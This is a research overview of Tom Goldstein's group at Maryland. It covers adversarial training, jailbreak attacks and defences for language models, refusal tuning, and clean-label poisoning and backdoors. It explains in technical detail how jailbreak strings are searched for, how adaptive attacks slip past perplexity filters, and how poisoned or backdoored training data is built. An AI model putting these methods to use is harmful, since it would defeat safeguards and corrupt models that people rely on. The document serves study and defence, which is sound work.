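# Tom Goldstein's research on LLM watermarking, data poisoning and adversarial robustness

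## Goldstein's career and the study of adversarial examples

Tom Goldstein is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland whose research group studies how people can attack machine-learning systems and which defences work. According to UMIACS, the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies, he received a doctorate in applied mathematics from UCLA in 2010 and held fellowships at Rice and Stanford before moving to Maryland. Much of his research concerns optimization, which means finding the settings that minimize some quantity, and has uses in medical imaging as well as machine learning. Optimization is also closely related to security, since training a model and attacking one are both optimization problems. Goldstein now holds the Volpi-Cupal endowed professorship, directs the university's Center for Machine Learning and leads the research on methods and metrics at TRAILS,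 an institute for trustworthy AI in law and society.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for much of the security work. It gave a team under Goldstein $3.1 million over four years to develop safeguards against "deception attacks", according to Maryland Today's *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures*. The project covered attacks that make small changes to a trained system's inputs and attacks that subtly change its training data. One of its aims was to prove mathematically that certain attacks cannot succeed. Students and postdocs led most of the papers. Ali Shafahi, first author of two papers that are important later in this report, already had a doctorate in civil engineering when he joined the group, according to the University of Maryland page on the lab's members.

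The group also works extensively outside security. In 2018 Hao Li, Goldstein and colleagues published a way to draw a network's "loss landscape", a picture of how its error changes as its weights change. In *Cramming* (2023), Jonas Geiping and Goldstein trained a language model on one graphics processor in one day. A 2025 paper by Geiping, Goldstein and others describes a "recurrent depth" model, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a word, so that much of its reasoning happens in internal numbers and never appears as text. Goldstein reached a wider public in December 2022 with a rough estimate that ChatGPT cost about $100,000 a day to run. SemiAnalysis' *the inference cost of search disruption* later put the hardware cost at $694,444 a day, assuming 13 million daily users.

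### Basic concepts

A neural network uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. The *loss* measures how wrong the output is on a given example. The *gradient* lists how quickly the loss would change as each weight changes. Training repeatedly computes the loss on a small batch of examples, then uses the gradient to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

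An attacker can use the same mathematics to raise the loss, by holding the weights fixed and changing the pixels of an image. This produces an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. The size of the alteration is limited by the *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. The attacker knows the weights in a white-box threat model but not in a black-box one. Under the usual threat model for images, the attacker can change every pixel by up to a small amount ε (epsilon), on a scale from 0 to 255.

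Language models need a few more terms. They read and write *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the *logit*, and a function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. *Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to the model. For a text of N tokens it is

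$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and random strings of characters score very high.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Most early defences against adversarial examples failed quickly. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke a whole set of recently published ones, and adversarial training was among the few that survived. The idea is to make adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had given it its standard form in 2017, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also adopts. For a training set of N images it amounts to

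$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(w;\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i).$$

Here x_i is the i-th image, y_i its correct label, δ_i the attacker's change to its pixels, ‖δ_i‖∞ the largest change to any single pixel, w the network's weights and ℓ the loss. The inner problem is to find the change of size at most ε that maximizes the loss on each image. The outer problem is to find the weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses over the data.

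Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so defenders approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from random noise, then takes K steps. In each step, it nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss and moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. Each step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, about as much work as an ordinary training step. With the weight update included, training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Using a single PGD step takes much less computation, but a network trained on one-step attacks resists only those attacks.

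*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) removed most of this extra computation by getting two updates from each backward pass. A backward pass can compute the gradients for the weights and the pixels together, but the standard method uses only one of them each time. The paper's algorithm uses both, updating the weights to lower the loss and the image to raise it. One update per image makes a weak attack, so the algorithm trains on each batch m times in a row, and the perturbation grows stronger with each repeat. To keep the total work constant, it divides the number of passes through the dataset by m. The last perturbation from one batch is the starting point for the next.

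The table shows the results of Shafahi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in a thousand classes. The attacks use PGD, with 20 steps and ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and 100 steps and ε = 4 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
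| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| CIFAR-10, free (m = 8) | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| CIFAR-10, standard PGD (7 steps) | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |
| ImageNet, free (m = 4) | 60.2% | 31.8% | 3,016 |
| ImageNet, standard PGD (2 steps) | 64.1% | 36.3% | 10,435 |

On CIFAR-10, the free method matches the standard one in about a seventh of the time. On ImageNet, it loses about four points of accuracy on both measures. A larger network closes that gap almost entirely but takes about 2.4 times as long to train, so the speedup falls from a factor of 3.5 to about 1.4. The Maryland group still needed far fewer graphics processors than earlier teams, which had used 53 and 128 to harden ImageNet models. It used four for about two days.

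Some defences appear to work only because they make the loss surface too rough for an attacker's gradients to be useful. To check for this, Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around a few test images and found that it was smooth, much like that of the standard method. The computation needed for the inner search is also the main obstacle to adversarial training of language models. A version of the same training gives some protection against poisoned data.

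### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Even in the best CIFAR-10 result in the table, the network misclassifies more than half of the attacked images. A year earlier, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) had used geometry to investigate whether any classifier could resist such attacks.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Suppose for simplicity that all images lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. Paint half of the sphere, and ask how much of the surface lies within a distance ε of the paint, counting the painted half itself. On an ordinary globe, with ε = 0.1, the answer is about 55 percent. In n dimensions it is at least

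$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\Big(-\frac{(n-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\Big).$$

With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −3,071 × 0.01 / 2, or about −15.4. The exponential is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, and multiplying it by √(π/8), or 0.627, gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. At most one point in seven million lies more than 0.1 away from the painted half. (Integrating the area directly gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a ninth of the bound.) So few points lie that far away because the squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates must add up to 1, which makes a typical coordinate about 0.018. A point 0.1 beyond the edge of the paint has one particular coordinate more than five times that size.

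A theorem called the isoperimetric inequality extends this to any shape. Among all sets that cover half of the sphere, the half-sphere has the least area within a given distance of it, so a set with a wiggly boundary is close to even more of the surface. If a classifier divides the sphere among several labels and one of them, say "cat", covers no more than half, the other labels together cover at least half. Almost every point in the cat region is therefore within 0.1 of a point with another label. This holds for any boundary shape and any training method.

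How the real cat pictures are spread over the space does matter. The theorem multiplies the leftover fraction by the peak density of the class, relative to an even spread. If cat pictures cluster so tightly that this peak exceeds about 7.4 million, the worked example guarantees nothing. Real photographs do cluster, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and they may even lie on a thin surface with no volume, which would make the density infinite. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that one can thicken the surface with a little random noise and apply the argument to the result, though they claim this only "in theory".

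The result also depends on how distance is measured. Pixel values actually fill a cube, since each has a minimum and a maximum, and the paper proves a similar result there for straight-line distance. The guarantee on the cube mostly disappears when the limit is on the change to any single pixel, as in the adversarial-training results above. The paper shows that this weak bound cannot be improved much, because some sets on the cube come close to it.

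One experiment suggests that images with more dimensions are not necessarily easier to attack. Goldstein and his co-authors enlarged the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the fundamental limit on robustness only scales with the size of the image. They then compared digits of 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 photographs of 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, which they attributed to the photographs' greater variety.

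They end by calling the question "ill-posed". Every dataset has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the attacker's budget and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also questions how the theorem applies to real images, arguing that if natural images sit well inside their regions, far from any boundary, then a theorem about most points in the region does not explain why attacks on natural images succeed. This objection seems right, because the theorem rules out perfect defence for classes that spread widely but does not establish that photographs form such classes.

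### Clothing, faces and patches

Changing what a camera records is harder than changing pixels in a file. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues tried to carry out an attack in the physical world, using a printed pattern to hide its wearer from an object detector, software that draws boxes around people in a picture. A detector assigns an "objectness" score to each of thousands of overlapping candidate boxes. If the attack suppresses one box, the detector can use another, so the pattern has to suppress all of them at once.

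The team therefore minimised the scores directly. They pasted a pattern onto the people in 10,000 photographs, at random brightness, angle and scale, and adjusted it by gradient descent to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i \max\{S_i+1,\,0\}^2,$$

where S_i is the score of the i-th box and a positive score means a detection. The formula spends no effort on scores already below −1. This was a white-box attack, since the team needed the detector's weights to compute the gradients. In simulation the pattern cut the average precision of a detector called YOLOv2, a standard measure of detection quality, from 63.6 to 10.7. A plain grey patch cut it to 48.0, so simply covering part of the body accounts for some of the drop.

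The patterns were less effective when printed. Posters still degraded most detectors but worked poorly when held upside down, which suggests that the pattern exploits something specific that the detector has learned. The team also photographed sweatshirts at ten locations. The YOLOv2 patterns hid the wearer about half the time, but the shirts worked much less well against other detectors. After tests with small paper dolls in paper clothes, the team attributed most of the loss in effectiveness to the camera's processing and compression.

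John Seabrook of *The New Yorker* visited Goldstein's office for a 2020 article on dressing against surveillance. Goldstein put on one of the sweatshirts, and Seabrook wrote that it made him "impossible to miss" to a human eye (quoted in MetaFilter's *Invisibility Cloak*, 2020). Seabrook also thought the pattern loosely resembled Georges Seurat's painting of a Sunday afternoon on the Grande Jatte (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2020). Wu and colleagues had noticed the likeness too and tested a crop of the painting as a control, but it did not consistently beat plain grey. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) warns that even a tested garment may stop protecting its wearer with the next version of the software.

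The group had more success with digital files. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) introduced a filter that people could apply to their photographs before posting them. With the filter, Amazon's face-recognition service returned the right person as its top match 0.6 percent of the time, down from 93.7 percent.

A "certified" defence against these attacks comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the label, whereas an empirical defence has only survived the attacks that someone has tried. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues gave the first such guarantee against patches. It held for 91.6 percent of MNIST digits with a 2 × 2 patch but only 30.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images with a 5 × 5 patch, and they thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. A certificate also does not guarantee that the label is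 correct. In *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), Amin Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein made natural-looking changes to images that exceeded the certified limit, and at one setting the misclassified results earned certificates more often than unaltered images did.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use adversarial training and are still trying to reduce the computation it requires. *SORA* (2026) uses the free method, which appeared seven years earlier, as a baseline, with eight replays per batch. It addresses an old problem: training on one-step attacks is prone to "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network still resists the one-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Defense That Attacks* used free training to build its hardened networks, then studied how such networks help an attacker craft adversarial examples against other models.

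Accuracy under attack has risen since 2019, largely because of bigger networks and much more training data. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74 percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, against a tougher set of attacks than the one in the table. Ordinary networks passed 95 percent on clean versions of these small, 32-pixel-wide images years ago.

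## Defences against jailbreaks of language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. At first people wrote jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues automated the work with a program that searches for a string of tokens to add to a forbidden request so that the model doesn't refuse it. The strings mostly look like gibberish. Strings that worked on open models, whose weights anyone can download, also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT.

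Two months later, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested whether older defences from computer vision would stop these attacks. The defences were a filter that detects attacks, two ways of rewriting the prompt before the model reads it, and adversarial training. The models were small open chatbots with about seven billion weights each. An attack counted as a success if the reply contained none of about thirty stock refusal phrases, such as "I apologize". This measure is crude because it also counts useless answers as successes.

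### Searching over tokens

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, and can therefore follow the gradient smoothly from an ordinary image to an adversarial one. Tokens have no in-between values. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers. But following that gradient almost always leads to a point between tokens, which doesn't correspond to any text that someone could type.

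*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to optimize prompts with gradients even though tokens are discrete. The algorithm keeps a set of working embeddings that can take any value. At each step, it finds the real token nearest to each working embedding, computes the gradient at those real tokens, and applies it to the working embeddings. The prompt changes only when small updates over many steps have moved a working embedding closer to a different token.

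The search was mainly meant to write better prompts automatically. Given a picture, it used 3,000 steps to find eight tokens that made an image generator produce similar pictures. On one dataset the results scored 0.697 for similarity, against 0.707 for a tool that needed a captioning model, a large bank of keywords and about 77 tokens. The team also pointed out a security problem. The image service Midjourney had banned a word to stop users from copying a famous photograph, and the search found a prompt that reproduced the photograph without the word.

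According to Jain and colleagues, this search was efficient but too weak to jailbreak a chatbot. Zou and colleagues' search could do so, but it was slow because it needed 513,000 model evaluations.

### The perplexity filter

The attack strings have a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a simple defence is to block any prompt whose perplexity is too high. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. Four gibberish tokens with a probability of 0.001 each have a perplexity of 1,000.

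But a long prompt can hide a short gibberish string. If 36 tokens as predictable as the phrase come before the four gibberish ones, the perplexity of all 40 is only about 5.6. The Maryland team therefore also tested a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and blocks it if any chunk's perplexity is too high. In the example, the last chunk has a perplexity of about 32.

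Each threshold is the highest score of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests without attack strings. The filter therefore flags prompts only for how unusual their text is, regardless of what they request. Across five models, the windowed filter caught every attack, while the whole-prompt filter missed about 1 percent of attacks on one model.

The whole-prompt filter also blocked 6.3 percent of harmless instructions on average, and the windowed filter blocked 8.9 percent. With Guanaco, one of the five models, the windowed filter blocked 16 percent. Jain and colleagues thought that a company could not simply discard so many harmless prompts. They suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence, or using the flags to look for malicious users.

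The team then tried an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The search now had to find a string that both jailbroke the model and had low perplexity, and it rarely succeeded. At the highest weight on low perplexity that kept the attack workable, the strings nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter but passed the windowed one only about 20 percent of the time. The most successful variant reached 32 percent. The team would have expected an optimizer to solve such a combined problem quickly on images.

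### Rewriting the prompt

Paraphrasing passes the prompt to a second model, here ChatGPT, and gives the chatbot only the restatement. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of an ordinary request but loses the exact tokens that an attack string depends on. Retokenization is milder because it changes only how the text is split into tokens. A tokenizer builds tokens by merging shorter pieces, and this defence skips a random share of the merges, so "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". The table shows how often each model complied, with retokenization set to skip 40 percent of merges.

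| Defence and model | Harmful request alone | With attack, no defence | With attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Paraphrase, Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Paraphrase, Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |
| Retokenization, Vicuna | 6% | 79% | 52% |
| Retokenization, Guanaco | 31% | 95% | 52% |
| Retokenization, Falcon | 78% | 70% | 78% |

With paraphrasing, Vicuna and Guanaco complied with harmful requests roughly as often as they did without an attack. Paraphrasing helped little with Alpaca, which answered almost any harmful request even without an attack. Alpaca's small drop came from ChatGPT, the paraphrasing model, sometimes refusing to paraphrase harmful requests. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions, by roughly 10 percent on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15 percent on Guanaco. The team suspected that part of this fall came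 from ChatGPT occasionally answering an instruction instead of rephrasing it. They also showed that an attacker who has the paraphrasing model's weights can make it repeat an attack string exactly, though this looked much harder if the operator keeps that model secret.

Retokenization was less effective. It cut the attack's success rate to about half on two models and gave no protection on Falcon, where the attack had already failed. It also raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered without an attack string from 6 percent to 11 percent. Safety training apparently teaches a model to refuse requests in their usual tokens, and this carries over less well when the tokens are broken up. The team suggested also breaking up tokens during training so that the model learns to refuse both forms.

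### Adversarial training without fresh attacks

Adversarial training needs fresh attacks at every step, but generating a single attack string for a language model could take hours on several GPUs. Jain and colleagues instead used harmful prompts that human testers had written for an earlier Anthropic project. They mixed these into the training data at a rate of one in five, with a refusal as the correct answer.

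An approximation of adversarial training that used no machine-made attack strings barely helped. Attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time against a model trained this way from the start of its instruction training, the same rate as against one trained normally. Further training of a finished chatbot cut its compliance with plain harmful requests from 95 to 89 percent, but attacks still worked 95 percent of the time. When the team also trained the model away from specific harmful answers, it repeated words such as "cannot" in reply to most instructions. These results are weak evidence about true adversarial training, which would train the model on machine-made attack strings.

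### The attacker's computing budget

The filter and the paraphraser did much better than similar defences for images, most of which attackers had broken. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to the amount of computation needed to search for an attack. An attack on an image can succeed after one gradient computation, and they estimated that the attack on language models took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks in computer vision.

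Goldstein and his colleagues concluded that language models need a different threat model from the one used for images. Limiting the size of the change makes sense for images because the attacker wants a person to notice nothing. Nobody checks a chatbot's prompts in this way, and the attacker can add as much text as the model accepts. The researchers therefore proposed limiting how many times the attacker can run the model. A longer string does not get around this limit, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings and the attacker can then test a smaller share of them. On this view, a defence that greatly increases the computation an attack needs is worth having even if someone with unlimited computing power could break it.

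Goldstein and his colleagues also thought it too strict to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, because companies keep their models' weights secret, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away without needing a jailbreak.

The argument depends on the search continuing to require a lot of computation, as Goldstein and his colleagues acknowledged. They wrote that better optimizers for text would return the field to a state "more like that of computer vision". They also wrote that whether anyone can prevent such attacks was a question "too big to answer in a single study".

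### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Two years later, gradient search over text was still unreliable, but attackers had other methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 newer defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads for its user. The original papers reported that attacks almost never succeeded against most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. In one set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in every case.

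This weakens the 2023 argument, which measured the attacker's effort by the computing power needed for a gradient search. A person can write a jailbreak in ordinary sentences with almost no computing power, and it should not trigger a perplexity filter. The evidence against the Maryland defences is indirect, since the 12 did not include perplexity filters or paraphrasing. The closest were four detectors, separate models that classify prompts as safe or malicious. Attacks beat three of them more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues still call detectors "useful—but limited", because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Three other defences involved training models on ready-made collections of attacks, much as the Maryland team had done, and at least 96 percent of the adapted attacks succeeded against them.

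They also warn that a defence is not secure just because attacking it takes a lot of computation. Breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has, but a cluster of GPUs might break one of these defences in a day.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations that an attack needs, on average, before it has succeeded on half of a set of harmful requests. A gradient search needed 20 times as much computation on the version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights as on the version with 0.5 billion, but an attack with ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much. They agree with the Maryland team that defenders should aim to make attacks require too much computation to be worthwhile. But attackers can choose their method, so what matters is how much computation the least demanding successful attack needs. On the larger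 model, templates needed less than a seventeenth of the computation that gradient search did.

Even the gradient search needed little compute. A run over 200 requests took at most ten hours on one graphics processor, or three minutes per request, and it succeeded 73 percent of the time on the larger Qwen2.5 model. No filter or paraphraser protected these models, so the figures are a baseline, and a defence would have to greatly increase the compute an attack needs.

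Attackers may also want more than a forbidden answer. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) showed that automated attacks can make models reveal hidden instructions or write without stopping, and asked whether anyone can confine a language model. Agents are models connected to tools such as web browsers. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported that agents are much easier to attack than models on their own, even for people who know nothing about machine learning.

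### Refusal Tokens and AegisLLM

A model that refuses readily is harder to misuse but turns away more harmless questions, and developers have often had to retrain a model to change this balance. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) made the balance adjustable without retraining. They added a special token to the start of every reply in the training data, one kind for refusals and another for ordinary answers. The model learns to produce one of these tokens first, and it refuses if the probability it gives to the refusal token is above a threshold chosen by the operator. For example, if that probability is 0.3, the model normally refuses at a threshold of 0.1 and answers at 0.5.

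The team trained a Llama 3 model and tested it on 1,000 questions that it should refuse and 379 similar but harmless ones. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of the 1,000 questions that the model refused, and is 1 for a perfect model. Before the team adjusted any threshold, training with refusal tokens raised the F1 score from 0.918 to 0.940 and cut refusals of harmless questions from 18.2 to 13.3 percent. Another version had a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal. Lowering the threshold for two of these tokens raised its F1 score from 0.935 to 0.946, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless questions. With only one refusal token, the same threshold led the model to refuse 22.8 percent of harmless questions.

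Little of this gain concerns safety. The model already refused 99.2 percent of unsafe requests without the tokens, and most of the improvement came on questions it should decline for other reasons, such as incomplete ones. The method also assumes a well-meaning user. The team acknowledged that an attacker could target the tokens and said that users of a hosted model should not have access to them.

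*AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) divides the decision whether to answer a question among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. An orchestrator sends questions that look safe to a responder and the rest to a deflector, which refuses them. An evaluator then checks the question and answer together and can send them back for a second look. This can catch an innocent-looking question that draws out a dangerous answer. Software tunes the agents' instructions on labelled examples, without retraining the underlying model.

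The system improved on the unprotected model by 51 percent on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. It wrongly refused 7.9 percent of prompts in a test of needless refusals, compared with 18 to 55 percent for similar methods. After tuning on only 20 examples, it also hid almost all of the model's knowledge on WMDP, a set of questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. That knowledge remains in the weights, so the protection works only while the operator controls access to them. Each harmless question also needs at least three model calls instead of one. The StrongREJECT result comes from a fixed benchmark, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well on fixed tests.

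## Poisoned and leaked training data

In *data poisoning*, an attacker tampers with training data to change how the trained model behaves, whereas a jailbreak works on a finished model. Developers often gather training data from the web automatically, so an attacker may only need to post altered pictures and wait for a program to collect them. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reports that a survey of 28 organisations found they feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

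Goldstein's group mostly studied *clean-label poisoning*, in which the altered examples still carry labels that look correct to a person. Suppose a smuggler wants an automated scanner to pass a specific suitcase. The smuggler makes tiny changes to some training pictures of harmless luggage, and the people who check the pictures notice nothing. The trained scanner does well on every test but classifies the smuggler's suitcase as safe.

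### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses a target image x_t and a wrong label y_adv for it, then looks for changes δ_i to some of the N training images that solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(w^*(\delta);\ x_t,\ y_{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*(\delta)=\arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(w;\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i).$$

The right-hand side represents the victim's ordinary training, which turns the poisoned data into weights w*. The left-hand side represents the attacker's goal of making a model with those weights mislabel the target. The attacker can change only a small share of the images, and no pixel by more than ε.

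To improve the poisons by gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss on the target after training. That means tracing the change through the whole training run, since each step starts from the previous step's weights. A run on CIFAR-10 takes roughly 100,000 steps, and the attacker would have to repeat the calculation for every update to the poisons. Numerical errors also build up. Even an exact gradient would be correct for only one run, and the victim's run will start from different random weights and take the images in a different order.

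### Three approximations

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, avoided the training problem by working with a network's *features*, the numbers that its last layer uses to tell classes apart. If f(x) stands for the features of image x, the poison is

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2.$$

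Here t is the target, say a fish, and b is an ordinary picture from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target, say a dog. The first term brings the poison's features close to those of the fish. The second keeps the picture looking like the dog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A person labels the poison "dog". When the victim retrains the last layer, the boundary between the classes shifts to put the poison on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too.

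One poison was enough for this in all 1,099 trials. Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that the test favoured the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images to fit. A single poison fails when the victim retrains every layer, because the early layers change and move the poison's features back among those of its own class. The team overcame this by using 50 poisons, each overlaid with a faint copy of the target.

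Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to the two-level problem with an algorithm that looks only two training steps ahead. It takes those steps on the poisoned data, measures the loss on the target and adjusts the poisons to lower it. To keep the poisons from depending on a single run, it averages the result over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarts networks from new random weights. MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks that the victim trains from scratch. With only 0.5 percent of the images poisoned, it also worked more than 15 percent of the time on Google's Cloud AutoML, which hides the network and its settings from users.

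Aligning gradients takes much less computation. If the attacker could add the target to the training data with the wrong label, it would push the weights in some direction g_t. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, altered correctly labelled images until their combined gradient g_p pointed the same way, by minimizing

$$1-\frac{\langle g_t,\ g_p\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}.$$

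This measure is 0 when the two directions match and 1 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the directions stay aligned during training and the steps are small enough, each training step also lowers the victim's loss for the wrong label. The attack enforces the alignment only at the weights of one already-trained network, but when the team measured the alignment during a victim's training, it stayed positive on average throughout.

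| Method | Images altered | Victim's training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs, dogs and fish | 1 of 1,801 (0.06%) | Last layer only | 100% |
| Poison Frogs, CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 (0.1%) | All layers, from pretrained weights | About 60% |
| MetaPoison, CIFAR-10 | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | From scratch | 40–90% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | From scratch | 90% |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | About 640 of 1.28 million (0.05%) | From scratch | 80% |

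The rows differ in network and in the size of the changes. In a direct comparison on one type of network, with 1 percent of CIFAR-10 altered, Witches' Brew succeeded 90 percent of the time and MetaPoison 42.5 percent. Geiping and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor, whereas their own method took less than four hours.

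The ImageNet attack is larger than it looks when stated as a percentage. A budget of 0.1 percent is about 1,280 images, all from the class whose label the attacker wants the target to receive. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so 0.1 percent is about the size of an entire class, and even the 0.05 percent attack alters half of one. An attacker who can post only a few pictures of each kind of object couldn't carry out either attack.

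### Backdoors and unusable data

Unlike the attacks above, which affect one chosen image, a *backdoor* affects any input that contains a trigger, such as a small coloured patch. Older backdoor attacks put the patch into the training images, where a person might notice it. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used gradient alignment to plant a backdoor without showing the patch during training. To make a network mistake patched dogs for cats, the algorithm computes the average gradient for many patched dogs labelled "cat", then alters ordinary cat pictures until their gradient points the same way.

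The algorithm picks the images with the largest gradients, which influence training the most, and retrains the attacker's own network on the poisoned data several times during the process. On CIFAR-10, with 1 percent of the data altered, these two additions raised the share of patched images that the victim misclassified as the attacker intended from 34 to 85 percent. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. On ImageNet, with 0.05 percent altered, the attack worked on 44 percent of patched images. Poisons made with one type of network succeeded only about 30 percent of the time on two others.

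An attacker may instead want to ruin a model completely. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used an already trained network to run an ordinary adversarial attack on every training image, and kept the correct labels. A new network trained on these CIFAR-10 images classified only 6.25 percent of clean test images correctly, less than the 10 percent expected from guessing. Fowl and colleagues attributed this to the features that the attack adds. A dog picture altered to look like a cat to a network contains cat features, so a new network learns to associate those features with the label "dog" and then classifies real cats as dogs. When the team changed the labels to match the added features, accuracy rose to 75.69 percent.

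A social media company could use the method to deter others from training on its users' photographs. In a face-recognition test, it cut accuracy on the protected people from 86 to 8 percent. The method can make photographs nearly useless for training, but the altered pictures do little harm to a company that has enough clean data from elsewhere. A network trained on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 82.3 percent accuracy, and adding the altered pictures raised that to 85.3 percent.

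### The benchmark's criticisms

Schwarzschild and colleagues, including Goldstein, tested whether success rates near 100 percent, which had suggested that poisoning was easy, would hold under realistic conditions. They studied four attacks closely. Two came from Goldstein's group. One was Poison Frogs, and the other was a successor that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons, introduced by Zhu, Huang and colleagues in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019). The other two were backdoor attacks. Under conditions close to those of the original papers, the four attacks succeeded 69 to 92 percent of the time. The team then changed one condition at a time.

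Many of the earlier results depended on unusual training. The original tests of Poison Frogs and Zhu's attack used an optimizer that was no longer the usual choice for image networks, and left out the random crops and flips that most developers apply to training images. With more standard training, the success rate of Poison Frogs fell from 92 to 51 percent and that of Zhu's attack from 88 to 19 percent. One of the backdoors fell to 18 percent on a more widely used network. Three of the four attacks dropped below 20 percent when the victim's network differed from the one the attacker had used.

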